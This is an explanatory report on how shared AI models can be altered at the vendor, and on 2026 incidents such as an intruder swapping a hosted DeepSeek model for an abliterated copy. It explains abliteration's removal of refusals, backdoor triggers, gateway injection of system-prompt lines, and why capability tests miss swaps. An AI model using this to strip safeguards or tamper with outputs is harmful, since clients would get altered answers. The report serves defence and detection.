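# Compromise of a Shared AI Model at Its Vendor, and Corrupted Outputs Across Many Client Institutions

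## How one AI model comes to serve many institutions, and where it can be altered

A vendor-side compromise of an AI model is an unauthorised change, made on the vendor's side, to the model or the systems that serve it. The vendor's clients then receive changed outputs even though nobody has broken into their own systems. The damage can spread furthest with a shared model, which one vendor runs for many separate organisations. A bank might use such a model to screen payments for fraud while a hospital uses it to summarise patient notes. Both are client institutions of the same vendor, though they may not know of each other.

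Institutions share AI models because few have all the specialised chips, data and engineers needed to train and run large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text and answer in ordinary language. Vendors therefore host the models and sell access over the internet, as Zhou, Luo and colleagues describe in *From Models to Services* (2026). For financial firms, the alternative is often to go without generative AI, according to *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), a report from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities.

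### The path of one request

Suppose a bank wants to know whether a card payment looks fraudulent. Its software assembles a prompt, the text the model reads. The prompt begins with a system prompt, standing instructions placed before every request (here, perhaps, to return a risk score and a reason). The software then adds the details of the payment and any records it has pulled from the bank's files. The model receives all of this as one continuous text, with no enforced boundary between the bank's instructions and the data.

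The software sends the prompt to an endpoint, the network address for a named model, either directly or through a gateway. A gateway is software that relays the traffic and typically holds the access keys and logs each call. Some clients use a router, a service that passes each request to one of several inference providers, which are companies that run models on their own machines and sell access to the answers. An inference provider may run a model it did not make, because some developers publish their models for others to host.

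At the endpoint, the vendor's gateway checks who is calling, applies usage limits and content rules, and meters usage. The vendor may add its own system prompt. Serving software then batches the request with other clients' requests and runs the batch through the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Each machine copied the weights from a stored file into its chips' memory when it loaded the model. The model generates the reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The reply passes through any vendor filters and returns by the same route as the request. The bank's software reads the score and holds or releases the payment.

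The bank ordinarily shares every part of the system with other customers. Their requests run side by side on the same chips and sometimes reuse the same intermediate results. Zhou and colleagues cite an audit from the second half of 2024 that detected stored prompt fragments at eight of 17 commercial providers. Seven of those eight shared the stored fragments across users.

### Points at which an attacker could change the answer

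An attacker could interfere at almost any step of this path, and the number of clients affected depends heavily on which.

| Point of alteration | What the attacker changes | Who receives changed outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The examples from which the model learns before release | Potentially every client of the finished model |
| Stored weights | The file that the vendor's machines load | Every client, once all the machines have loaded the altered file |
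| Copy in memory | The numbers on one running machine | Only requests that land on that machine, until it reloads the weights |
| System prompt | The standing instructions | Every client whose requests carry the vendor's prompt; one client, if the prompt is that client's own |
| Serving code | The software that batches requests and turns the model's calculations into words | Everyone, if the vendor installs the code on all its machines; some requests, if only on a few |
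| Gateway or router | The request itself, or the machine to which it goes | Clients who connect through that gateway or router |
| Returned text | The reply, after the model has finished | Everyone, at the vendor's output filter; a reseller's customers, at the reseller; one client, on that client's own network |

Large vendors run many copies of a popular model at once, so a change to one copy in memory affects far fewer users than a change to the stored file. A restart erases a change in memory, but an altered file survives restarts and spreads as copies reload it. Poisoned training data is even harder for the vendor to undo, because there may be no clean file of that model to restore. The vendor would then have to retrain the model or return to an older one.

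A stored model can also do harm before it answers anything, because some file formats let it carry program code that runs when a machine loads it. Zhou and colleagues report that a scan of Hugging Face, a public site where developers share models, found 91 malicious models and nine malicious dataset scripts of this kind. An attacker who altered a model file could therefore take control of the machine that runs the model as well as the model itself.

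The table's last column describes who is exposed, but an exposed client may not see any wrong outputs. A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when a particular trigger is present in the input. An attacker who plants one in the training data or the weights alters the model for every client, but only requests that contain the trigger come back wrong. Someone who controls the gateway or the serving code could be just as selective, tampering with one bank's requests and leaving every other client's alone.

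How far a compromise spreads depends partly on how clients receive the model. Some institutions, commonly in finance, healthcare and government, hold the weights in an environment that they control or audit themselves. A change to the vendor's serving code or running machines would not affect them, but corrupted weights would still reach them with the next delivery. Other clients buy from a reseller. Zhou and colleagues point out that the reseller claims its model comes from a certain developer, but the customer cannot verify which model is answering without some additional mechanism. Many vendors will also adapt a model to one customer's data, sometimes with an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the common ones. Tampering with an adapter inside the vendor's systems harms only that customer, whereas tampering with the common weights can harm every customer whose adapter relies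 on them.

An attacker who targets a single institution either manipulates the model's inputs, for instance by planting instructions in a document that the institution's software will retrieve, or tampers with the institution's own copy of the model. The vendor's other clients still receive normal answers.

Much of the research on what a provider could do to its customers assumes a dishonest provider that swaps in a cheaper model to save money. In a vendor-side compromise, the vendor is usually a victim too. The research is still relevant because an intruder with full control of the vendor's systems can do whatever a dishonest vendor could. An honest vendor, though, has every reason to help find the problem once someone suspects it.

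### Confidentiality, availability and output integrity

Security specialists usually classify harms by which of three properties they damage. Confidentiality means that only people entitled to see the prompts, replies and weights can see them. Availability means that the service responds to client requests. Output integrity, the property at stake here, means that clients receive the answers the promised model would have given if it had not been altered.

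The definition of integrity needs some care, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random and may answer the same question differently twice. One changed answer therefore proves nothing, and the comparison has to cover the whole spread of possible answers. Zhou and colleagues write the condition like this:

$$D\big(S(x),\,M^{*}(x)\big)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every request }x\text{ in the client's workload}$$

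Here $M^{*}$ is the model in the contract and $S$ is whatever actually answers. $S(x)$ and $M^{*}(x)$ are the probabilities each assigns to every possible reply to the request $x$, and $D$ is an agreed measure of the distance between them. The small allowance $\varepsilon$ covers harmless numerical differences that arise when the same weights run on different chips or in different batches. The paper calls this service integrity and adds a second condition, on honest billing, that has no bearing on corrupted outputs.

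A service can meet this condition and still give bad answers. If the unaltered model generates a fictitious payment history, or follows an instruction that a fraudster hid in an invoice, the client has still received the model it paid for. Zhou and colleagues class following the hidden instruction as a failure of behavioural integrity, which is whether a model follows the rules its vendor and the client have set.

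If the training data was poisoned before the model's release, the corrupt model is itself $M^{*}$, so the inequality holds and a comparison with the vendor's reference copy will find no difference. The paper therefore lists poisoned data and backdoors under behaviour. The distinction makes no practical difference to a client that has approved a fraudulent payment, so the word "unaltered" in the definition of output integrity has to cover training as well.

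Of the three kinds of harm, a loss of integrity is the hardest to notice. An outage is obvious at the first failed request. A leak may stay secret for a long time, but the client would recognise the stolen material if it surfaced. A corrupted fraud score arrives on time and in the right format, like any other score. The bank requested the score because it did not know the answer, so it has nothing at hand to check the score against.

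In a hypothetical case, the unaltered model misses 3 in every 100 fraudulent payments and the altered one misses 6. The bank's losses from missed fraud double, but no single miss is suspicious, because the unaltered model also missed some. To have an 80% chance of catching the change, with a 5% risk of false alarm, the bank would need roughly 250 payments confirmed as fraudulent, and it learns of many of those only when customers complain.

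A client that wants better evidence than this can run a black-box test or obtain attestation. A black-box test only sends requests to an endpoint and examines the replies. Attestation is cryptographic evidence, usually rooted in hardware, of which software and weights a machine is running, and the vendor must agree to supply it. Researchers have studied the problem fairly little. Of the 120 papers on the security of hosted models that Zhou and colleagues classified, 44.2% dealt mostly with behavioural integrity. Service integrity, availability and cost, and accountability together made up 13.3%.

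### How many institutions depend on how few suppliers

The most detailed figures come from finance, where regulators and universities have asked firms directly whose models they use. In the *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, Garvey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI supplied 76% of the financial firms they surveyed worldwide, Google 57%, Anthropic 35% and the Chinese developer DeepSeek 15%. About 63% of the firms had built internal workflows on outside models. OpenAI also supplied 48% of the financial regulators in the survey.

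The four percentages add up to 183, so many firms must use more than one supplier, and those firms may be able to cross-check an answer or switch. OpenAI also sells several models, and an attacker who altered one would reach the clients of that model. The 76% is therefore best taken as an upper limit on the share of firms that could be direct clients of any single OpenAI model.

British data show that financial firms now get more of their important AI systems from outside suppliers. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published on 26 October, presents a survey that the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Of the 196 respondents, 105 completed the full questionnaire. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 86% of the firms were using AI and that third parties supplied 39% of their AI systems, up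 from 33% in 2024. Among the systems that firms rated highly material, the third-party share rose from 35% to 53%. The regulators warn that changes in the sample and scope limit direct comparison between the surveys, but sampling alone would not easily explain an 18-point rise in the most important category.

The three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of the relationships that firms reported in 2026. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that the top three model suppliers made up 44% of all the model providers that firms named, compared with 73% for cloud. This suggests that models were the less concentrated market in 2024, and that a weakness at a cloud company could have reached more firms than a weakness at a model developer.

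The damage a corrupted answer can do depends on whether a person reads it first. In the full British survey, 80% of firms had deployed AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps, and 46% had systems that could execute actions within set rules. Only 2% had given agents broad autonomy, and no more than 9% used them, or planned to within a year, for sensitive jobs such as initiating payments or executing trades. Most corrupted outputs would therefore still pass a person before doing damage, though according to DIGIT only about half of the firms reported ongoing monitoring of their AI systems.

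All these surveys can miss cases where products from different sellers run on the same underlying model. A bank may buy fraud screening from one company and a customer-service assistant from another, and regard them as independent suppliers. If both companies send their requests to the same endpoint, an alteration there affects both products. Financial regulators use the term nth-party provider for a firm further down the supply chain of an institution's direct supplier.

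Garvey and colleagues also surveyed companies that sell AI products to the financial sector, and 33% of them used Anthropic's models. If a bank bought from three such companies, and each independently had a one-in-three chance of relying on Anthropic, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one did, even if the bank had no contract with Anthropic. This estimate is rough, because a company may use a model in its own office and not in its product, but it suggests that counts of direct contracts understate how many institutions depend on one supplier.

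The Financial Stability Board's *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) described the market for ready-made models as highly concentrated. In 2025 the Board found the same tendency and attributed it to the cost of entering the market. It also noted that firms can avoid depending on one vendor by using models with published weights, which they can store and run on their own machines. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026), a note for the International Monetary Fund, lists reliance on a small number of major AI and cloud providers among five structural weaknesses of the financial system. The note focuses mainly on attackers who use AI to find holes in common software. That threat differs from an altered model but spreads through the same shared suppliers.

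Nobody seems to have a full map of who depends on which model. When the Financial Stability Board surveyed its members in early 2025, it received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Many respondents asked firms about third-party AI in general, but only a few asked how critical the systems were, or used public data to study concentration further down the supply chain, where hidden reliance on a shared model would show up.

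## The replacement of a hosted DeepSeek model at Prime Intellect, November 2026

In November 2026 an intruder replaced a model that Prime Intellect, an inference provider, was selling access to. Clients received the replacement's answers for just over two days. The company's account, *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026*, is only a few paragraphs long, but it gives exact times and test results.

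### The swap

The model was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek publishes its weights on Hugging Face under the MIT licence, which lets anyone download them, change them and sell access to the result. Running the model is harder because it needs more memory than a single AI chip normally holds. According to DeepSeek, it has 552 billion weights, which fill roughly 550 gigabytes at one byte each.

Prime Intellect sold access to the model through an endpoint named deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash. An endpoint sends requests to one or more deployments, which are groups of machines running a model. At 01:24 UTC on Sunday 8 November, the intruder replaced one deployment with an abliterated copy, which had been modified to rarely or never refuse a request. The copy answered requests for 53 hours and 11 minutes, until 06:35 UTC on Tuesday 10 November. Prime Intellect refers to "a deployment" and does not say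 whether it was the only one, so other machines behind the same endpoint may have been running the original model throughout.

The intruder needed enough control of Prime Intellect's machines to load different weights, but did not have to know how to alter a model, because the substitute weights were already public. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 similar models in July, with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored".

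Nobody has reported any effect on DeepSeek's own service or on the other companies that host V4.1 Flash.

### What abliteration does to a model

Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. Abliteration edits a trained model's weights to remove this behavior. In the models that researchers have examined, refusal depends heavily on one narrow pattern of internal activity, which is largely separate from the activity the model uses to recall facts or do arithmetic. Suppressing the pattern therefore removes most refusals and leaves most other abilities intact.

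A jailbreak, the better-known way to get around a refusal, is a prompt that tricks the model into answering. It works in one conversation and doesn't change the weights, so other users still get refusals. An abliterated model complies with a plainly worded request from anyone, and the person asking may not know that the original model would have refused.

An abliterated copy also has the same number of weights as the original, in the same arrangement, so it should run on the same chips at about the same speed. An operator who watched only response times and error rates would probably notice nothing unusual.

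The intruder did not change the rest of the system. Prime Intellect found no change to the chat template, which separates instructions, user messages and replies in the text the model reads. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, and the serving configuration were also unchanged. Replies would have arrived in the usual format, and nothing suggests that the intruder interfered with clients' system prompts.

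### What the tests found

Prime Intellect ran the modified weights through five benchmarks. Three of them consist of harmful requests, and the results were stark.

| Benchmark | Number of prompts | Original model's refusals | Substitute's refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 100 | 98 (98%) | 1 (1%) |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 304 (97%) | 2 (0.6%) |
| HarmBench | 240 | 198 (82.5%) | 0 |

The original model refused 600 of the 653 prompts, and the substitute refused three. Of the 53 prompts that the original did not refuse, 42 were from HarmBench.

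The other two benchmarks measure ability. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 very difficult science questions. In τ-bench, the model plays a customer-service agent that must use software tools and follow a company's rules while dealing with a simulated customer. Prime Intellect says the change of weights did not affect either result, but it does not publish the scores. *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), a press report, describes the scores as identical, which is a stronger claim than the company made.

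The difference matters a little, because a test of 198 questions cannot detect a small loss of ability. A model with a true success rate of 90% would typically score about two points above or below that on a test of this length. Two models can also get the same number of questions right while missing different ones. The results are good evidence that the substitute was about as capable as the original, but they do not show that it gave the same answers.

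An agent in τ-bench often has to turn a customer down, for instance when somebody asks for a refund that the company's rules forbid. If the score held up, the substitute was presumably still enforcing such rules. Abliteration had removed the refusals that DeepSeek trained into the model, but apparently not its willingness to follow restrictions in a client's own instructions.

The effect on a client depended on what it used the model for. A bank that used the endpoint to score card payments for fraud, for example, would probably have seen much the same scores during the swap as before, because the original model would hardly ever refuse such a request. A company that ran a homework helper for teenagers would have been worse off if it had relied on the model to refuse a question about making explosives. For that company, the service clearly failed the test of output integrity, because the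 unaltered model would have given a very different reply.

The benchmarks are little help for uses in between, because none of the five tests measured whether the substitute's judgement had shifted on sensitive subjects. A hospital might ask a model about dangerous doses of a drug, or a social network might ask it whether a message amounts to a threat. The original would probably answer many such questions, perhaps with more caution than the substitute.

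Nobody has shown that the swap made any factual answer false, and abliteration is not designed to make a model give false answers, so the incident is not an example of corrupted fraud scores or medical summaries. However, a client that tested the endpoint during those 53 hours with a standard exam in science or tool use would very likely have concluded that nothing was wrong, so clients cannot rely on such tests to detect a swapped model.

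A better check would have been to send the model requests that the real one reliably refuses. Even a handful would almost certainly have exposed this swap, though they might miss weights that kept the refusals but had some other fault, such as a backdoor. Somebody who can load one set of weights can generally load another of the same design, so the mildness of this substitute reflects the intruder's choice more than any limit on the access. Still, it is harder to build a model that is wrong only where the attacker wants it to be than to download a ready-made abliterated one.

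### The intruder's proxy and the clients' prompts

The intruder also ran a proxy, a program that relays traffic between two others. Prime Intellect mentions the proxy only in passing, while explaining why it believes nobody stole clients' data, and does not say what it was for. It might have steered requests to the substitute model, or given the intruder private use of that model. The company says it recovered "every version" of the proxy, so the intruder evidently revised the program at least once.

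Prime Intellect says that the program did not copy prompts or replies, although a program in that position could in principle have copied all of them. Its investigators examined the disks and memory of every machine involved and have records of the processes that ran during the intruder's sessions. They found nothing that read or transferred the content of requests. The company also reports that the intruder did not reach its other clusters, alter any other model or obtain keys or customer credentials.

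That evidence is fairly detailed and better than a bare assurance, but it all comes from the company, which names no outside investigator. An intruder who controls a machine can sometimes delete or falsify its records, and Prime Intellect has not said whether it kept copies somewhere the intruder could not reach. The company is suitably careful to say only that it has found "no evidence" that prompts or replies were recorded or left the cluster.

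Prime Intellect runs its endpoints under zero data retention, a promise not to keep what clients send or receive, and says that it does not log requests. This protects privacy but makes the damage harder to repair. The company advised clients who depended on the model's refusals to review their outputs from the period, but it could not do the review for them because it had no copies. Only clients who had saved their replies could look for answers that the original model would have withheld.

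### How clients found out

Some of the affected clients had not dealt directly with Prime Intellect. They had sent their requests to OpenRouter, which routes requests to more than 600 models from more than 80 providers. Rašić (2026) explains in *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security* that OpenRouter chooses the provider by price, speed, quality or whatever else the customer has specified. A customer who asked only for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash could easily have used Prime Intellect without having heard of it.

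Faisal reports that OpenRouter emailed affected customers about the swap and that one of them, a developer known as Theo, of the chat application T3 Chat, posted the email publicly. According to the email, "an attacker with administrative access made the swap". The phrase means that the attacker had the powers of the people who run the system, but it does not explain how the attacker got in.

Faisal credits OpenRouter with revealing the swap but gives no date for the email. Prime Intellect published its advisory on 19 November, nine days after the swap ended, and said it had contacted all affected customers, but did not say when. A client that first heard on the 19th would have had no reason during those nine days to doubt the answers it had received.

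The warning also had to pass through intermediaries to reach users. Prime Intellect would ordinarily see OpenRouter as its customer and might not know who had made a given request, so OpenRouter had to pass the warning on. T3 Chat has its own users, who are one step further from Prime Intellect. Nobody has reported whether any of them received answers from the substitute model, or whether anyone told them about it.

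Rašić advises OpenRouter customers to decide which providers they trust and "pin" them, so that requests go nowhere else. This is a sensible precaution against providers that misuse customers' data, but it would not have prevented this swap. A client who had pinned Prime Intellect would have sent all its requests for the model to the compromised endpoint, while a client who let the router choose might have sent only some there. Pinning makes it clearer whose security a client depends on, but it also ties the client to that company.

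Anyone who relied on public announcements could have missed the incident. On 22 November, OpenRouter published a general post, *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), after researchers caught attackers stealing prompts from other hosting companies, as described in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026). OpenRouter's post links to security announcements from Novita, Phala and Together, but not Prime Intellect, and does not mention the swap. Prime Intellect's advisory contains a hidden instruction asking search engines not to index the page. This may be a default setting for that part of the company's website, but it makes the advisory harder to find for clients who do not already know of it.

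### Who noticed, and when

Prime Intellect has not disclosed how the intruder got in, how many requests the substitute answered, or who first noticed it. The number of requests should be the easiest of these to estimate, because a company that charges for usage normally counts requests or tokens even if it keeps none of the text. Without the prompts, though, Prime Intellect probably cannot work out how many of those requests the original model would have refused.

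Faisal's report gives two further times that are not in the advisory as it stood on 22 November. Faisal writes that traffic began moving back to the original model at 05:38 UTC on 10 November, and that the endpoint has served no requests since 03:07 UTC on 13 November, after the cluster went out of service. Faisal gives no source for either time. They could come from OpenRouter's email or from an earlier version of the advisory, though the advisory shows no sign of revision.

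The first time fits the official account well. If traffic started to return at 05:38 and the substitute gave its last answer at 06:35, the changeover took 57 minutes, which is plausible when machines have to reload a large model. The second time is more puzzling because it means the endpoint stayed open for almost three days after the original model returned.

The published times are consistent with two accounts. Prime Intellect may have spotted the substitute on 10 November, after 53 hours, restored the original and then shut the cluster down once it understood how far the intruder had got. Or the intruder may have put the original back and the company discovered the swap only afterwards, in which case the swap might have gone on for much longer had the intruder wanted it to.

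Clients could do little to settle the question themselves. Some hosting companies can supply attestation, which Miller (2026) explains in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, but Prime Intellect mentions none for this endpoint. The company said its investigation was ongoing and promised to update the advisory if its assessment changed.

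## Break-ins at AI hosts and gateway software in 2026

The intruder at Prime Intellect changed what clients received. In the other break-ins of 2026 at AI hosts and makers of gateway software, attackers stole data, and nobody has reported a falsified answer. But in at least two of those cases the attackers had enough control to change answers, and in several more they may have had it.

The difference usually depends on whether an intruder had only read access, which allows copying files or traffic, or also had write access, which allows replacing them. In their public notices, the companies focus on what intruders took and often leave out what the intruders could have changed.

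### Secrets planted in two million prompts

The broadest evidence comes from Dragos, a security company that specialises in industrial systems. Between July and November 2026, its researchers sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services and hid unique web links and working credentials in each one. Moore (2026) announced in *Three breaches, endless leaks* on 19 November that the prompts had exposed break-ins at three hosting providers. The earliest break-in began in mid-July. Constantin reports that none of the providers knew about the intruders until Dragos told them.

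Security researchers call a planted secret of this kind a canary token. One type Dragos used was an AWS key, which works like a user name and password for Amazon's cloud. The key opened an empty account. Dragos put the key in a single prompt, sent the prompt once and recorded where it went. Nobody could guess the key, so anyone who later tried to log in with it must have got it from a copy of that prompt.

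A couple of hundred such keys, which Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October, exposed the largest breach. According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), the attacker took every request Dragos sent in those periods and tried some of the keys within hours. Someone used secrets from two of the providers on a single rented server, so the same attacker appears to have been inside both at once.

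The provider had rejected some of the stolen requests before any model ran, so Dragos concluded that the attacker was copying traffic where it first arrived, not on the machines that run the model.

The published findings don't show whether this attacker could also have changed answers, which depends on how the copying worked. Hosts generally pass requests and replies through the same front-end machines, so someone who controlled the software there could have edited a payment record on its way to the model or a fraud score on its way back. The attacker could not have changed anything with access to only a log or a duplicate stream of the traffic.

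At Together AI, another host, the known access was to stored customer prompts rather than the live model. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one of the company's AI coding agents accidentally published a credential to a private store of customer prompts, which an intruder downloaded. Together AI had collected the prompts for testing, mostly on four days in June and July. The downloaded data included five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted. Reading stored prompts does not let an intruder change new replies, so the theft alone is not evidence that the intruder could tamper with the model.

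### What canary tokens miss

Canary passwords reveal a break-in only if the intruder uses them. An intruder who wanted patient records and ignored passwords would have set off no alarm, so Dragos's count of three compromised providers is a minimum.

The alarm also depended on Dragos seeing attempts to log in, which would have looked the same whether the intruder had rewritten every reply or none. An intruder who rewrote replies but never tried a stolen key would have gone unnoticed. To catch such an intruder, somebody has to examine the replies and know roughly what the promised model would have given.

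A visit to a planted link is weaker evidence than the use of a planted key, because security software often opens links automatically to check whether they are dangerous. The systems of one Chinese AI lab, which Dragos does not name, fetched links from more than half of the seeded prompts Dragos sent to its models. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, responded to OpenRouter's findings on 24 November. According to *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of the affair, MiniMax said its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests and automatically visited some of those links. MiniMax has since switched this off on the routes it identified.

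The Hacker News also reports that prompts sent to American hosts that resell the unnamed lab's models triggered the same link-fetching system, so at least some of what those hosts received was reaching the lab. A client that chose an American host to avoid depending on the lab's own systems might still depend on them without knowing it.

Dragos also found leaks that required no break-in. On one marketplace, individual sellers offered models at the lowest prices and logged the prompts that came through. Some appeared to use home internet connections. One planted key reached the marketplace through a router that quietly forwarded part of its customers' traffic there. The router's operator has since told Dragos that it stopped doing this.

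A seller in this position can change answers as well as read prompts, because the client receives whatever text the seller returns. Dragos found one seller adding about 1,000 hidden tokens, perhaps 750 words, to every prompt, which is the closest thing in the study to altered answers. The added text would become part of the model's input and could change the replies a little or a lot depending on its content, which the press accounts do not describe.

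### OpenRouter's response

OpenRouter announced on 22 November that it had removed three providers and notified all potentially affected customers. It also withdrew 125 endpoints from its list of endpoints eligible for zero data retention, some purely as a precaution. The findings included no breach of OpenRouter itself. As of 1 December, the company had not named the three providers, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). They may not be the same three that Dragos found compromised.

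Withdrawing the label makes sense because some of the stolen requests had carried it. A promise not to store prompts doesn't stop an intruder from copying them as they arrive.

OpenRouter is also adapting Dragos's method to run such checks continuously, and it is tracing network paths to find providers that forward requests to third parties. The tracing matters most for output integrity, since a company that secretly receives a request may also answer it. None of the measures OpenRouter listed compares the replies with those of the promised model, so a repeat of the Prime Intellect swap could pass all of them.

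### Two breaches at Fireworks AI

Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers, disclosed two breaches that took place in October 2026. On 6 October it discovered that somebody was using its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) explains that the intruder had reached settings that customers stored for evaluation jobs, including keys and tokens for other services. In its first notice, Fireworks said it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets or live traffic.

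A month later, after outside investigators had examined the breach, the company disclosed that the intruder had reached more customer data. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that this included "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of customers. The earlier statement was presumably honest, but it was based on three days of investigation. Early assurances of "no evidence" from other companies deserve the same caution.

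The second breach began on 23 October, when attackers attacked a cloud company that hosted Fireworks's research and development machines. The next day they used that company to reach the machines and run their own program, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). A person familiar with the matter told reporters that the breach involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data.

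It is unclear whether either breach would have let the attackers change outputs. Copying a customer's unfinished model does not alter the original. The attackers could have corrupted the finished model by replacing the unfinished one with an altered copy, but only for that customer, and only if the stolen credentials allowed writing as well as reading. An intrusion into development machines is more worrying, because engineers often use them to prepare software for live servers. Nobody has reported that the attackers planted anything there.

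Fireworks says it has no evidence that live prompts or outputs leaked, and that it has seen no successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems since 25 October, according to the Chinese news report *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026). These statements are reassuring about theft, but the published accounts do not directly address whether outputs were altered.

The breaches also affected companies that used Fireworks. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) explains that Notion, which makes workplace software, had relied on Fireworks to run some of the models in its product. Fireworks first contacted Notion on the evening of 2 November, nine days after the second breach, and Notion had cut the connection by the following morning. If an attacker had altered one of the models Notion used, it could have given users wrong answers under Notion's name throughout those nine days.

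The intruder used Fireworks's valid credentials to read drivers' licence data in a cloud environment that Uber had built for the vendor, and Uber's alerts did not go off. An intruder who used valid credentials to change a model might likewise look like an employee doing routine work.

The attacker at Cursor, which makes a programming tool, went beyond theft. The company says that a key it had issued to Fireworks gave access to a store of records from its coding agents. Credentials in those records led to a tampered copy of an extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which Cursor's marketplace served for about 11 hours on 29 October. The tampering affected software and not a model's answers, but it shows how stolen AI records can let an attacker alter what other people receive. David notes that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion was behind the incidents at Uber,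 Cursor and Notion.

Most of these attackers probably settled for theft because they wanted money. Fireworks linked the early October breach to a criminal group that engages in LLMjacking, the use of stolen credentials to run AI models at the victim's expense, often to resell the access. Greig reports that Google's security researchers saw fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day. These thieves want the model to work normally, because buyers are paying for good answers and the host may investigate bad ones. An attacker with a different aim could use the same access differently.

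### An intruder on a live server at NEAR AI

The clearest case of an attacker in a position to change answers is a smaller break-in at NEAR AI. The company's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes how an intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang, the open-source software the company uses to run models. The flaw let the intruder run code on one inference server, where requests were being processed on 8 November. The company says the intruder could have observed those requests, including ones customers had sent in its confidential mode.

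Someone who can run code inside the serving software can, in principle, change the words in a reply. The intruder might have had to work carefully to avoid crashing the server, but would not have needed to change the weights. NEAR AI lists the account details, chat histories and keys that the intruder obtained, but does not say whether anyone altered a reply or whether its investigators checked. The only clients at risk were probably those whose requests went to the affected server, unless the intruder used the wider access that followed to reach others.

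The confidential mode relied on hardware that hides data from the machine's owner and operator. It offered no protection here because the faulty software ran inside the protected area. NEAR AI repaired its own servers and reported the flaw to the SGLang project, whose software other hosts also use.

### LiteLLM and the power of a gateway

LiteLLM is open-source gateway software. A company that installs it can reach models from many vendors through one interface.

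Encryption protects a request on its way to the gateway and again on its way to the vendor, but the gateway has to decrypt the request to decide where to send it. The gateway therefore handles the system prompt, the customer's data and the model's reply as readable text. Routers such as OpenRouter do the same, and a request may pass through several such relays before it reaches a model.

If a bank uses a model to score payments for fraud, an attacker who controls the bank's gateway could add a line to the system prompt telling the model to trust a particular merchant. The attacker could also change the model's name in the request so that a weaker model answers, or change a returned score from 91 to 19. The vendor's model would still be working correctly. The bank could detect the change by comparing its records with the vendor's, but only if both had kept them.

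Attackers compromised LiteLLM's releases twice in 2026. In March they published malicious versions on the Python Package Index, the public repository programmers use to install Python software. Investigators later linked that campaign to a hacking group called TeamPCP, and Australian police have charged two alleged members.

*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) traces the October attack to May, when LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. The company noticed and removed the file but did not revoke the key. In October, an attacker used the key to enter the tool and took a token that gave control of all of LiteLLM's code repositories on GitHub. The attacker then released a version of LiteLLM that contained software for stealing credentials.

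The malicious version stayed online for about two hours. The security company Wiz counted around 49,000 downloads. The number of affected organisations is probably much smaller, because automated systems often download the same package many times. Within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing which AI models stolen AWS credentials could reach. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release.

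This access would almost certainly have allowed changes to outputs. The attacker chose the code that LiteLLM's users installed, and that code ran whenever Python started on an affected machine, even in programs unrelated to LiteLLM. On a gateway machine, different code could have edited requests and replies. Removing the package from the public library would not have ended the danger, because installed copies would have kept running until somebody deleted them. The reported code stole credentials and is not known to have altered a model's answers.

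Many companies run LiteLLM on their own machines, so a poisoned release breaches the client's systems as well as the supplier's. Such an attack is closer to the SolarWinds case, in which hackers hid malicious code in a routine software update, than to the swap at Prime Intellect. But for customers of a host or reseller that relays their traffic through LiteLLM, it would resemble the Prime Intellect swap, because they could receive altered answers without having installed anything.

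### Hugging Face in July

An attack on Hugging Face could have spread further still, because many hosts and institutions download models from it. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of the company's production infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and several service credentials.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications that users publish on the site). The company also checked its published software packages and container images (ready-to-run bundles of software) and found them clean. The company does not say whether any of the stolen credentials would have allowed changes to public models.

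The disclosure came on 16 July, days after the company detected the intrusion and while the investigation was still under way. However, tampering with a stored model is easier to rule out than tampering with live answers, because anyone who kept an earlier copy of the file can compare the two and detect a change to even one of the model's billions of numbers.

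## Vendor changes that reached users without warning: Grok, ChatGPT and Claude

The swap at Prime Intellect is a single case and cannot show how long changed answers usually go unnoticed, but changes by vendors' own staff provide more evidence. Between February 2025 and June 2026, staff at xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic altered what users received without warning them, and the companies later published many of the dates.

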